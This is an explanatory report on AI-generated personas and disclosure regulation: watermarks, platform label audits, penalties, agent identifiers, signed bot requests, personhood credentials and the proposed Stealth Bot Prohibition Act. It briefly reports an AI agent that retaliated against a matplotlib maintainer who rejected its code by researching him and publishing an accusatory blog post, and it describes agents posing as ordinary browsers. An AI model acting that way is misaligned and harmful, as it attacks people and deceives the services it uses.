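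By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code on marking, according to the European Commission (2026). They included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but Suno, Midjourney, ElevenLabs and xAI were not on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the law and can show compliance in other ways. Harry Chang made his liver video with tools from Google, HeyGen and ElevenLabs, of which only Google had signed.

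### Missing and unreliable detectors

In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for the detection tools that companies were supposed to provide. They chose 13 companies whose traffic exceeded California's original threshold, including large AI developers, avatar makers and audio generators. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Only one of the other companies had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator.

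The EU's grace period can't explain the seven missing tools, because California's duty applied at once. Some companies may have been late, while others may have thought a general C2PA checker was enough. SB 1000 now expressly allows companies to rely on a suitable third-party tool, so a company without its own detector may comply, but it must still offer people a way to check its content.

Even thirteen working detectors would be awkward to use. A regulator who doesn't know which system made Tolley's picture has to try them one by one, since a negative result from Google's detector doesn't rule out Midjourney. A positive result is much more useful, because these tools look for a mark that the company deliberately added, unlike the detectors that estimate whether a text or song resembles AI output.

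### What platforms did with test uploads

Most people will never check a picture with a detector, so they depend on labels. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* divides these into labels that creators add themselves and labels that platforms add after finding metadata or another signal. Someone running an undisclosed AI persona won't add a label, so only the platform's label can inform the audience.

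Indicator tested these labels by posting AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It ran one audit in October 2025 and another in March 2026, described in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. The Post uploaded its single Sora video to eight platforms.

| Test | What the testers posted | What the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 posts (33%); Pinterest did best, at 55% |
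| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | YouTube only, in a description that viewers had to open |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos, on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |

All eight platforms in the Post's test also removed the signed record that OpenAI had added to the video, so a reporter who downloaded the clip afterwards would have had no record to inspect. YouTube's note read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

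Every platform except Instagram did better in March than in October, and the remaining failures depended on how AI companies recorded an image's origin. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Google put a statement of AI origin inside C2PA data, while Meta put it in an older kind of photo metadata. LinkedIn read C2PA data but not Meta's format. Pinterest read Meta's format and OpenAI's C2PA data, but couldn't interpret the version Google used.

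LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore each recognised the content from two of the three companies, which is why both scored 67%. An operator using a format that a platform never reads could post hundreds of pictures without a label, whereas if the failures were random, the next post might be caught.

These tests were also easy, because Indicator used tools from companies that had promised to mark their content, and the platforms had promised to label it. Someone who wants to hide a persona can choose a generator that doesn't mark its output, or post screenshots. In October 2025, the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor signed metadata.

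The Emily Hart persona is an example of the gap. Sam, the Indian medical student behind her, used Google's Gemini, which watermarks its images with SynthID, so Google could probably have recognised many of Emily's pictures. But her followers were on other companies' platforms. Fast Company Middle East's *AI labels were supposed to help users spot fakes* contrasts what platforms promised about AI labels with what those followers saw.

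California will add duties for large online platforms to those for AI companies on 1 January 2027, under an amendment described in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*. The Post says platforms must make information about whether AI generated or altered a piece of content "conspicuously available". As passed in 2025, the amendment also forbids them to knowingly strip provenance data. Compliance would fix the failure the Post found, but it wouldn't restore data that an operator removed before uploading.

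### Finding somebody to fine

A mark usually identifies the AI company rather than the customer. California's unique identifier could help to identify the customer if the company's logs connect it to an account, because a regulator with the necessary legal powers could then ask for the name and payment details. But the act doesn't require the company to know who its customers are, and an operator can use false details, as Wilson Kaharua did when he wrote as Joseph Wales.

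In the EU, enforcement may be split between authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model. It can demand information, inspect premises within the EU, order companies to keep documents and impose fines. But it supervises users of such a system only if they belong to the same business as its maker. If Tolley's operator used Gemini, the AI Office would check whether Google marked the picture, while a national authority would deal with the missing label.

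Rules are even harder to enforce against foreign operators. EU law may apply to a student in India whose persona reaches Europeans, but a national authority can't easily collect a fine in India. American states have the same problem, but they do have power over companies with local offices and customers. This is a good reason to place duties on AI companies, platforms and sellers. For example, a regulator can make a platform label an account even if it can't reach the operator.

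A regulator would have the weakest case against an anonymous operator abroad who runs an open model, posts by hand and sells nothing. The posted file may contain no hidden mark, no AI company has logs, and no payment identifies the operator. Only the platform's login records would remain, and they might point to a rented server.

### Penalties and results

The maximum penalties vary enormously.

| Rule | Who can be penalised | Maximum penalty |
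|---|---|---|
| California's bot law (SB 1001) | The person using the bot | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law |
| New York's synthetic performer law | The advertiser | $1,000 for a first violation, $5,000 for later ones |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The AI company | $5,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The AI company or the professional user | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
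| US federal rule on fake reviews and testimonials | The business | More than $50,000 per violation |

FairNow's *What is the California AI Transparency Act?* gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation. As passed in 2024, the act counts each day as a separate violation, so a company that ignored it for a year could owe about $1.8 million. New York's penalty for a first violation is much lower.

The EU's maximum fine would rarely threaten a small operator, because the limit for small and medium-sized businesses is the lower of the two amounts. A one-person business that earns €100,000 a year from an AI influencer could be fined at most €3,000, or 3% of that.

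Coverage of Foster, Melanskia, the Velvet Sundown, Blanchard and the other exposed personas reports no fine or prosecution under a disclosure law, and there is no known case against any of them under SB 1001, New York's law or Article 50. A regulator could still have sent warnings or settled privately. The lack of cases means little for New York and the EU, because their laws are only months old and most of the personas predate them. SB 1001 has been in force since July 2019, but its conditions about automation and intent make it hard to use against these personas.

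The consequences so far have come from others. Platforms removed accounts, publishers withdrew articles, and Humann sued a competitor over AI-made doctors.

US authorities have used consumer protection law against fake people for longer, though the best-known cases involve identifiable businesses. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with the owner of Devumi, a company that sold fake followers and views. The judgment was $2.5 million, most of it suspended once the owner paid $250,000. In 2024, NGL Labs agreed to pay $5 million to settle several allegations by the FTC and the Los Angeles district attorney. They alleged, among other things, that its messaging app sent users computer-generated messages that seemed to come from real people, then sold them a subscription that promised to reveal the senders.

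Like the operator of an undisclosed persona, NGL used invented people to make money. But the FTC could find NGL through the company's app and didn't have to trace it from an anonymous persona.

The federal rule in the table, in force since October 2024, bans testimonials by people who don't exist, including AI-made ones. It could apply to an invented customer who praises a face cream. It wouldn't cover Jessica Foster posing with Messi, because she wasn't giving an opinion about a product.

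The video advertising company Billo (2026) points out that many American campaigns fall outside the California, New York and EU rules. Its chief executive expects most brands to disclose anyway, because following three sets of rules costs more than labelling everything. That may be true of well-known brands, but a seller behind an anonymous company who expects never to be identified saves money by ignoring all three.

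### Unmasking real people

Stronger powers to find operators would also affect people with good reasons to hide. In *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), the legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argued that enforcing a bot disclosure law could unmask people who write their own posts, because the authorities may have to identify who runs an account before deciding whether it is a bot.

People can also report an account as a bot in the hope that the investigation will reveal who runs it. A company might do this to an anonymous employee whose posts annoy it. An early version of California's bot law would have required platforms to investigate accounts that users reported. Legislators dropped this requirement after critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that it would silence real people.

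One answer is to require evidence before unmasking an account. Some American courts already ask a person suing an anonymous critic to show a credible case before a platform has to identify the critic. A similar rule could protect accounts suspected of being AI personas, but how well it would work depends on what the disclosure law covers.

If a law requires a label on realistic AI-made faces, a regulator can check Tolley's picture for a watermark without knowing who posted it. A positive result would justify asking for the operator's name. If the law covers only automated accounts, the best evidence is in the platform's login and posting records, which may also identify the operator. Lamo and Calo's objection is therefore much stronger against laws that depend on automation.

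Hidden marks can also put people at risk. If a dissident uses an AI-made face to stay anonymous, a unique identifier in the file could lead the authorities to the AI company's records. California's act offers some protection. The checking tools it requires generally can't reveal personal information found in a file without that person's consent, and companies can't keep or use personal information from the tools beyond what the act strictly requires. But these limits apply to the tools, so a government with a court order could still ask for the customer's account records.

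### What labels do to an audience

Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage found that AI labels were effective at informing people that content was fake, according to the Post. It is less clear how much the labels change what people later believe.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. More than nine in ten participants who saw a label believed it, but the arguments changed their opinions by about the same amount whichever label they saw.

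Those messages made arguments, which can be good whoever wrote them. A label would probably weaken a personal testimonial more, such as Tolley's story about her knee. The Zurich accounts used both arguments and testimonials, so a label might have weakened some of their comments more than others.

Labels can also make people too suspicious. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even true ones. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. A newspaper that discloses its use of AI may therefore lose some trust to a synthetic site that doesn't.

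Missing labels can mislead people too. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. Participants who saw no warnings were willing to share about 30% of the false headlines. Those who saw warnings on some headlines were willing to share about 36% of the unmarked false ones, apparently because they assumed somebody had checked them. The warnings were about falsehood rather than AI, so the size of the effect may differ for AI labels. Maurice Jakesch, a social scientist quoted by IPTC, has similarly worried that incomplete AI labelling could affect trust in unexpected ways.

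A missing label is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-made, and the platform never labels a real one by mistake.

| Share of AI pictures labelled | Unlabelled AI pictures | All unlabelled pictures | Chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 14%, Instagram's rate in March 2026 | 172 | 972 | 18% |
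| 67%, the best rate in March 2026 | 66 | 866 | 8% |

At Instagram's rate, a missing label is almost no evidence that a picture is real. At the best rate, it helps with ordinary users' pictures, but much less with pictures from a persona whose operator chose a generator the platform can't recognise.

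## Identifiers for AI agents and proof of personhood

A watermark can show that AI made a picture, but it doesn't show who posted it. Other proposals would identify the user of an account or the software visiting a website. People often discuss these proposals together, although they have three separate aims:

- to disclose that an AI is acting
- to trace the AI to the person or organisation that runs it
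- to prove that a user is human, without revealing which human

Suppose software posts as Ruth Tolley, the imaginary ferry captain. If it announces that it is software, her followers still don't know who runs it. If instead the forum has the operator's name on file, her followers may believe that Tolley exists. If the operator proves that they are human, that proof is accurate even though Tolley is invented.

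### A disclosed agent with an unknown operator

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project had reserved that task for human contributors. The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

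Rathbun's website described it as an AI agent, so nobody had to expose it as AI, but Shambaugh couldn't tell who ran it. The agent used OpenClaw, free software that people can run on their own computers, so there was no obvious company to ask for the operator's name. Later that month the operator came forward anonymously, described the agent as a social experiment and denied having told it to write the attack. The Zurich accounts were also revealed by a confession.

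A rule requiring agents to disclose that they are AI would have changed little in the matplotlib case. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) discusses such a rule, comparing it to bot-disclosure laws, but also proposes a unique identifier for each agent. This could link an agent's actions to its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. With such an identifier, the site hosting matplotlib's code could have contacted the agent's operator without publishing their name.

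### Identifiers and permission to act

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. In a simple version, the identifier has two parts:

**system identifier : instance identifier**

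An AI agent's ID can have two parts. The first is the same for everyone who uses that version of the system, and the second is unique to the session. The ID can also link to a description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created.

Links between agents could help investigators find a network. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that starts several others to make scam phone calls. The telephone service records each caller's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. But a scammer could avoid this by running the agents privately or choosing an AI company that doesn't issue IDs. The researchers suggest that the telephone service could refuse calls from agents without an ID.

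The ID does not have to name the user. Chan and colleagues think attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when an AI system controls critical infrastructure. They recommend limited experiments and would still let agents without IDs use services.

A public registry can disclose more about AI agents in a field where people already publish under their own names. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype for AI systems that contribute to scientific research. Each record lists the agent's name, model, published work and human operator. A journal could ask for the identifier when it receives a manuscript. The same registry would be much less suitable for a forum for pseudonymous writers.

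An identifier doesn't show that anyone has authorised the agent to act. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, would add that information by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "sign in with" buttons. Their design uses three signed digital statements, called tokens:

1. A user token from an identity provider describes the person.
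2. An agent token identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limits.
3. A delegation token, signed by the person, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

A shop could use these tokens to check that an agent may spend up to £50 on somebody's groceries this week. If the agent caused trouble, the shop would know who had authorized it. The design works well for people who want a shop to trust their agent, but the operator of an undisclosed persona doesn't want the agent to be identified.

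South and colleagues also suggest that forums for humans could admit agents acting for verified people. Readers of such a forum would know that a person was responsible for each account, but not whether a person had written the posts.

### One signed request, step by step

Websites normally identify visiting software by its user-agent string, a line of text that the visitor supplies and can easily falsify. Web Bot Auth adds a signature that is much harder to fake. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft of the method.

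Willison found an early example in a request from ChatGPT's agent. Its user-agent string presented it as the Chrome browser, but the request also carried a signature. The process works like this:

1. **Key.** OpenAI creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on its website.
2. **Signature.** When the agent wants to open a page, its software lists the website's name, the page's location, the type of request and the domain of the company behind the agent. It adds the time, an expiry time one hour later and a random string, then signs everything with the private key.
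3. **Lookup.** The website reads the company's domain from the request, opens the directory there and finds the public key whose ID matches the one in the request.
4. **Check.** The website uses the public key to test the signature. The test fails if someone has changed any of the signed details. The website also rejects the request if it has expired.
5. **Decision.** The website now has good evidence that the request came from OpenAI's software, and can admit it, slow it down or refuse it.

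An impostor can copy the line that names ChatGPT but can't sign a new request without the private key. Resending a copied signed request might work for a short time, so Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* recommends short expiry times. A website can also refuse a request if it has already seen the random string in it.

The signature in this example covers where the request is going, but not any text the agent submits. It doesn't identify the user either. If Tolley's operator told ChatGPT's agent to post a comment about seaweed capsules, the forum could tell that OpenAI's software had sent it. Tolley's readers wouldn't know that unless the forum labeled the comment.

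Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, distinguishes bots that their owners direct from tools that customers direct, and has a "signed agents" category for the latter. Its *The age of agents* lists ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first members. A signature from a service like these identifies the company that runs it, not the customer directing it.

### Issuing and showing a personhood credential

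*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) addresses the third aim, proving that a user is human. Its proposal relies on the fact that AI can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded a company that develops the human-verification system World ID. The paper says it does not endorse any particular system.

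Suppose that Ruth Tolley is a real person who wants a verified account on a ferry forum. One possible system would work as follows:

1. Tolley shows her passport to an issuer, such as a government agency. The issuer checks that nobody has used this passport to get a credential before, and records that someone now has.
2. Her phone creates a pair of keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer lets her add the public key to a list of valid keys. It does not record which one is hers.
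3. When the forum asks for proof, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof. This shows mathematically that she has a private key matching some key on the list, without revealing which one.
4. The phone also calculates a code for this forum, called a nullifier.
5. The forum checks the proof and looks up the code. If the code is new, Tolley gets a verified account. If it already belongs to an account, the forum can refuse to verify another.

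In a simple version, the code is

**nullifier = hash(private key, name of the forum).**

The same key and forum always give the same code, so Tolley can't register twice with one credential. A different website gets a different code, so the two sites can't use the codes to match her accounts. The zero-knowledge proof must also show that she calculated the code correctly, or she could make up a new one each time.

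The forum never learns her name, and the issuer doesn't learn that she joined. If the forum bans her, it can recognise her code when she returns. This would have been a problem for the Zurich team and anyone else who replaces banned accounts with new ones.

Adler and colleagues would limit each person to one credential per issuer, but they want several issuers so that no single institution controls access. A person could therefore have several verified accounts. Credentials would also expire or require regular checks, because people might lose, lend or sell them.

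### Standards and adoption in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on signed bot traffic in October 2025. Its charter, IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), says that websites want to manage access, and that websites and bot owners both want protection from impersonation. The group planned to send its main specifications to the IETF's steering group by April 2026.

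Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, published a revised draft on 6 August, so their specification evidently missed its target date. Companies have started using the method anyway. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how websites can recognise signed requests from its cloud browser.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage, having launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026 and asked for comments on a concept paper about the agents' identities and permissions. The paper mainly concerned agents that organisations use in their own work, where an employer can decide which agents get access. Anonymous personas on social networks have no employer to control their access.

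The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents published by academic researchers in February 2026, found that most had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Some were designed to look like a person using an ordinary browser. The survey covered well-known products, whose makers have reputations to protect, so it probably can't show the behavior of people who build software to deceive.

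### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A company may have a business reason to hide its agent. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI agent that can shop for the user. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that the agent entered customers' Amazon accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon said that it had asked Perplexity to stop and that agents should identify themselves.

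Perplexity replied that the agent acts for a customer who has given permission, so it should have the same access as the customer. It also accused Amazon of protecting its own shopping business. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of password-protected Amazon accounts, and an appeals court then put that order on hold.

A signature could show that Comet sent a request, but not whether the customer's permission is enough for access. It would also make Comet easier to block. Amazon has a reasonable interest in knowing what software accesses its customers' accounts, but it also competes with other shopping services. If websites use identification mainly to exclude rivals, agent makers will have good reason to avoid identifying their agents.

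The IETF group recognises part of this problem. Its formation notice, *WG Action*, says the group's planned guidance will address "impacts on the openness of the web".

### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

In July 2026 three members of Congress introduced a bill that would penalise some concealment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) defines a bot broadly as software that accesses a website or other internet source, including an AI agent. It would prohibit two things:

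- using a bot that fails to disclose its identity and purpose, in a way reasonably likely to damage or burden a website's technical or commercial operation
- intentionally disguising a bot as a human user "in connection with a generative AI model or service"

Under the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, the Federal Trade Commission could seek up to $53,000 for each violation, and states could also sue. The House bill was still in committee on 23 September (Brown, 2026, *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*). Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced the bill in the Senate on 18 November.

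The bill's main purpose is to control AI companies that copy material from websites. AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission* reports that the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade association, wrote the bill. The association's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026) counts 131 organisations that supported the Senate version.

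Even so, the second prohibition might cover the Zurich team, which used generative AI to pose as ordinary users. Unlike California's bot law, the bill doesn't require a commercial or political purpose, and it has no exception for research. A court might still limit it to bots that gather material for AI systems.

The bill would do little for a persona's audience, because it requires a bot to identify itself to the website's operator but not to readers. A bot could identify itself to Reddit and still post a comment about its supposed childhood without telling readers it is a bot.

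A Web Bot Auth signature wouldn't be enough to comply either, because the bill requires an accurate user-agent string and a statement of purpose. The ChatGPT request that Willison examined had a valid signature, but its user-agent string named Chrome.

The bill could also hinder the people who expose personas. Brown points out that journalists and researchers use automated tools to investigate websites without alerting their subjects. Suppose a reporter scans a suspected synthetic news site with software that looks like an ordinary browser and uses an AI model to assess the articles. That might count as disguising a bot in connection with generative AI. If the software announced its purpose, the site's operator could block it or show it different pages.

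In *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Daly and Noble (2026) object to requiring all bots to identify themselves. They note that people depend on automated crawlers to search and archive the web. Badly behaved crawlers can overload a website, but a rule against that wouldn't require every harmless bot to identify itself.

### The proposals applied to exposed personas

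Most of the exposed personas would have avoided these systems easily, some without trying.

| Persona or network | Agent identifier or signed request | Personhood credential |
|---|---|---|
| The Velvet Sundown | No agent is known to have run the accounts | The operator could pass, but the four musicians would still be invented |
| Jessica Foster | Nobody outside knows whether software posted the pictures | A real person could open the account |
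| Margaux Blanchard | No agent is known to have sent the emails | The credential would not confirm a name or a career |
| South Florida Standard | Readers visit the site, so it has no need to send them signed requests | A website doesn't need a verified social media account |
| Zurich accounts | A signature could have identified the software, if the team had used one | Reddit could have limited the number of verified accounts |
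| Malaysian network of about 1,000 accounts | The operators had no reason to identify their software | The operators would have needed many people's credentials |

Agent identifiers apply only when software acts online. They do not cover someone who generates a picture of a soldier and uploads it by hand, because no agent is involved.

A personhood credential can make an invented face more convincing. OnlyFans said an ID-verified creator owned the account linked to Foster. If Instagram had put a "verified human" badge beside her pictures, many followers would probably have taken it to mean the woman in them was real. A platform could make such a badge clearer by stating on it that a person controls the account but that the platform has not checked the face or name.

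### Refusing unsigned traffic

Supporters can reply that websites don't have to rely on honest operators, because a website could refuse any agent that doesn't sign its requests. An operator who wanted to use an agent there would then have to identify it. This works well when only agents have a reason to visit, as with a service built for AI assistants.

Requiring IDs from AI agents is much harder on a social network than on a service that deals only with agents, because people's browsers don't sign their requests, and refusing everything unsigned would block nearly all the human users. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) acknowledges that services that also deal with other kinds of visitors may find it harder to require IDs.

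A social network could require each visitor to provide either an agent's signature or proof of personhood. But a person could open a verified account and then let software control it through an ordinary browser, as the Notre Dame researchers did with their bots. The platform would still have to look for automated behaviour, which an operator can disguise.

### Limiting accounts per person

Credentials are more useful against networks. If a forum accepts credentials from three issuers and allows one account per credential, each person can have at most three verified accounts. Under that rule, the Zurich team would have needed at least 12 people to verify its 34 accounts, and the Malaysian network 334 people for 1,000 accounts.

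The protection depends on how easily operators can buy credentials. If people sold all three of theirs for $20, an operator would pay the 334 sellers $6,680, which a company that sells artificial views could probably afford. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets people verify unlimited accounts. People at these farms would pass the check and then hand the accounts to AI. Limiting the number of accounts per credential makes each credential less valuable to such a business, and short expiry dates force it to keep paying for new ones.

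A credential based on an in-person check would be harder to forge than the driving licence that Wilson Kaharua used, but the rightful holder could still sell it.

A limit on accounts per person also doesn't stop someone who needs only one. Adler and colleagues argue that this person will have more trouble spreading misleading content without other accounts to amplify it. That is probably true of a political campaign that depends on seeming popular. But Jessica Foster and Melanskia each gained a large following on one Instagram account, so an attractive persona may need little artificial support.

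### Privacy and exclusion

Identifying agents can reveal a lot about the people who use them. An ID that stays the same for months could let companies track an agent across websites, much as cookies track a browser. Chan and colleagues also warn that governments could force an AI company to reveal which customer is behind an ID, or that hackers could steal the records linking IDs to customers. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, criminals could also steal the IDs. An innocent customer might then have to explain what somebody else's agent had done.

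Personhood credentials protect privacy better in theory, since neither the issuer nor the website needs to know who is behind an account. But a website can still recognise people through their browsers, and a dishonest one could ask for a passport photograph while pretending to renew a credential. People may also hesitate to criticise a government that issued their credential, even if the government can't trace how they use it, and few could check the cryptography themselves.

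Other people couldn't get a credential at all. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document. An issuer could scan eyes or fingerprints instead, but it would then have to handle very sensitive data. Authorities in several countries have investigated Worldcoin, which scans irises. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to dissidents or block the equipment needed to issue them.

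Optional credentials would reduce these harms but also weaken the signal. Suppose a forum has 9,500 real users and 500 personas, and none of the personas is verified.

| Share of real users who verify | Unverified real users | Unverified personas | Chance that an unverified account is a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 10% | 8,550 | 500 | 6% |
| 90% | 950 | 500 | 34% |

Readers can infer almost nothing from a missing badge when few people verify. Once nearly everyone has verified, they have good reason to suspect an unverified account, yet about two-thirds of those accounts still belong to real people. If the forum banned every unverified account, it would shut out 950 people to remove 500 personas.
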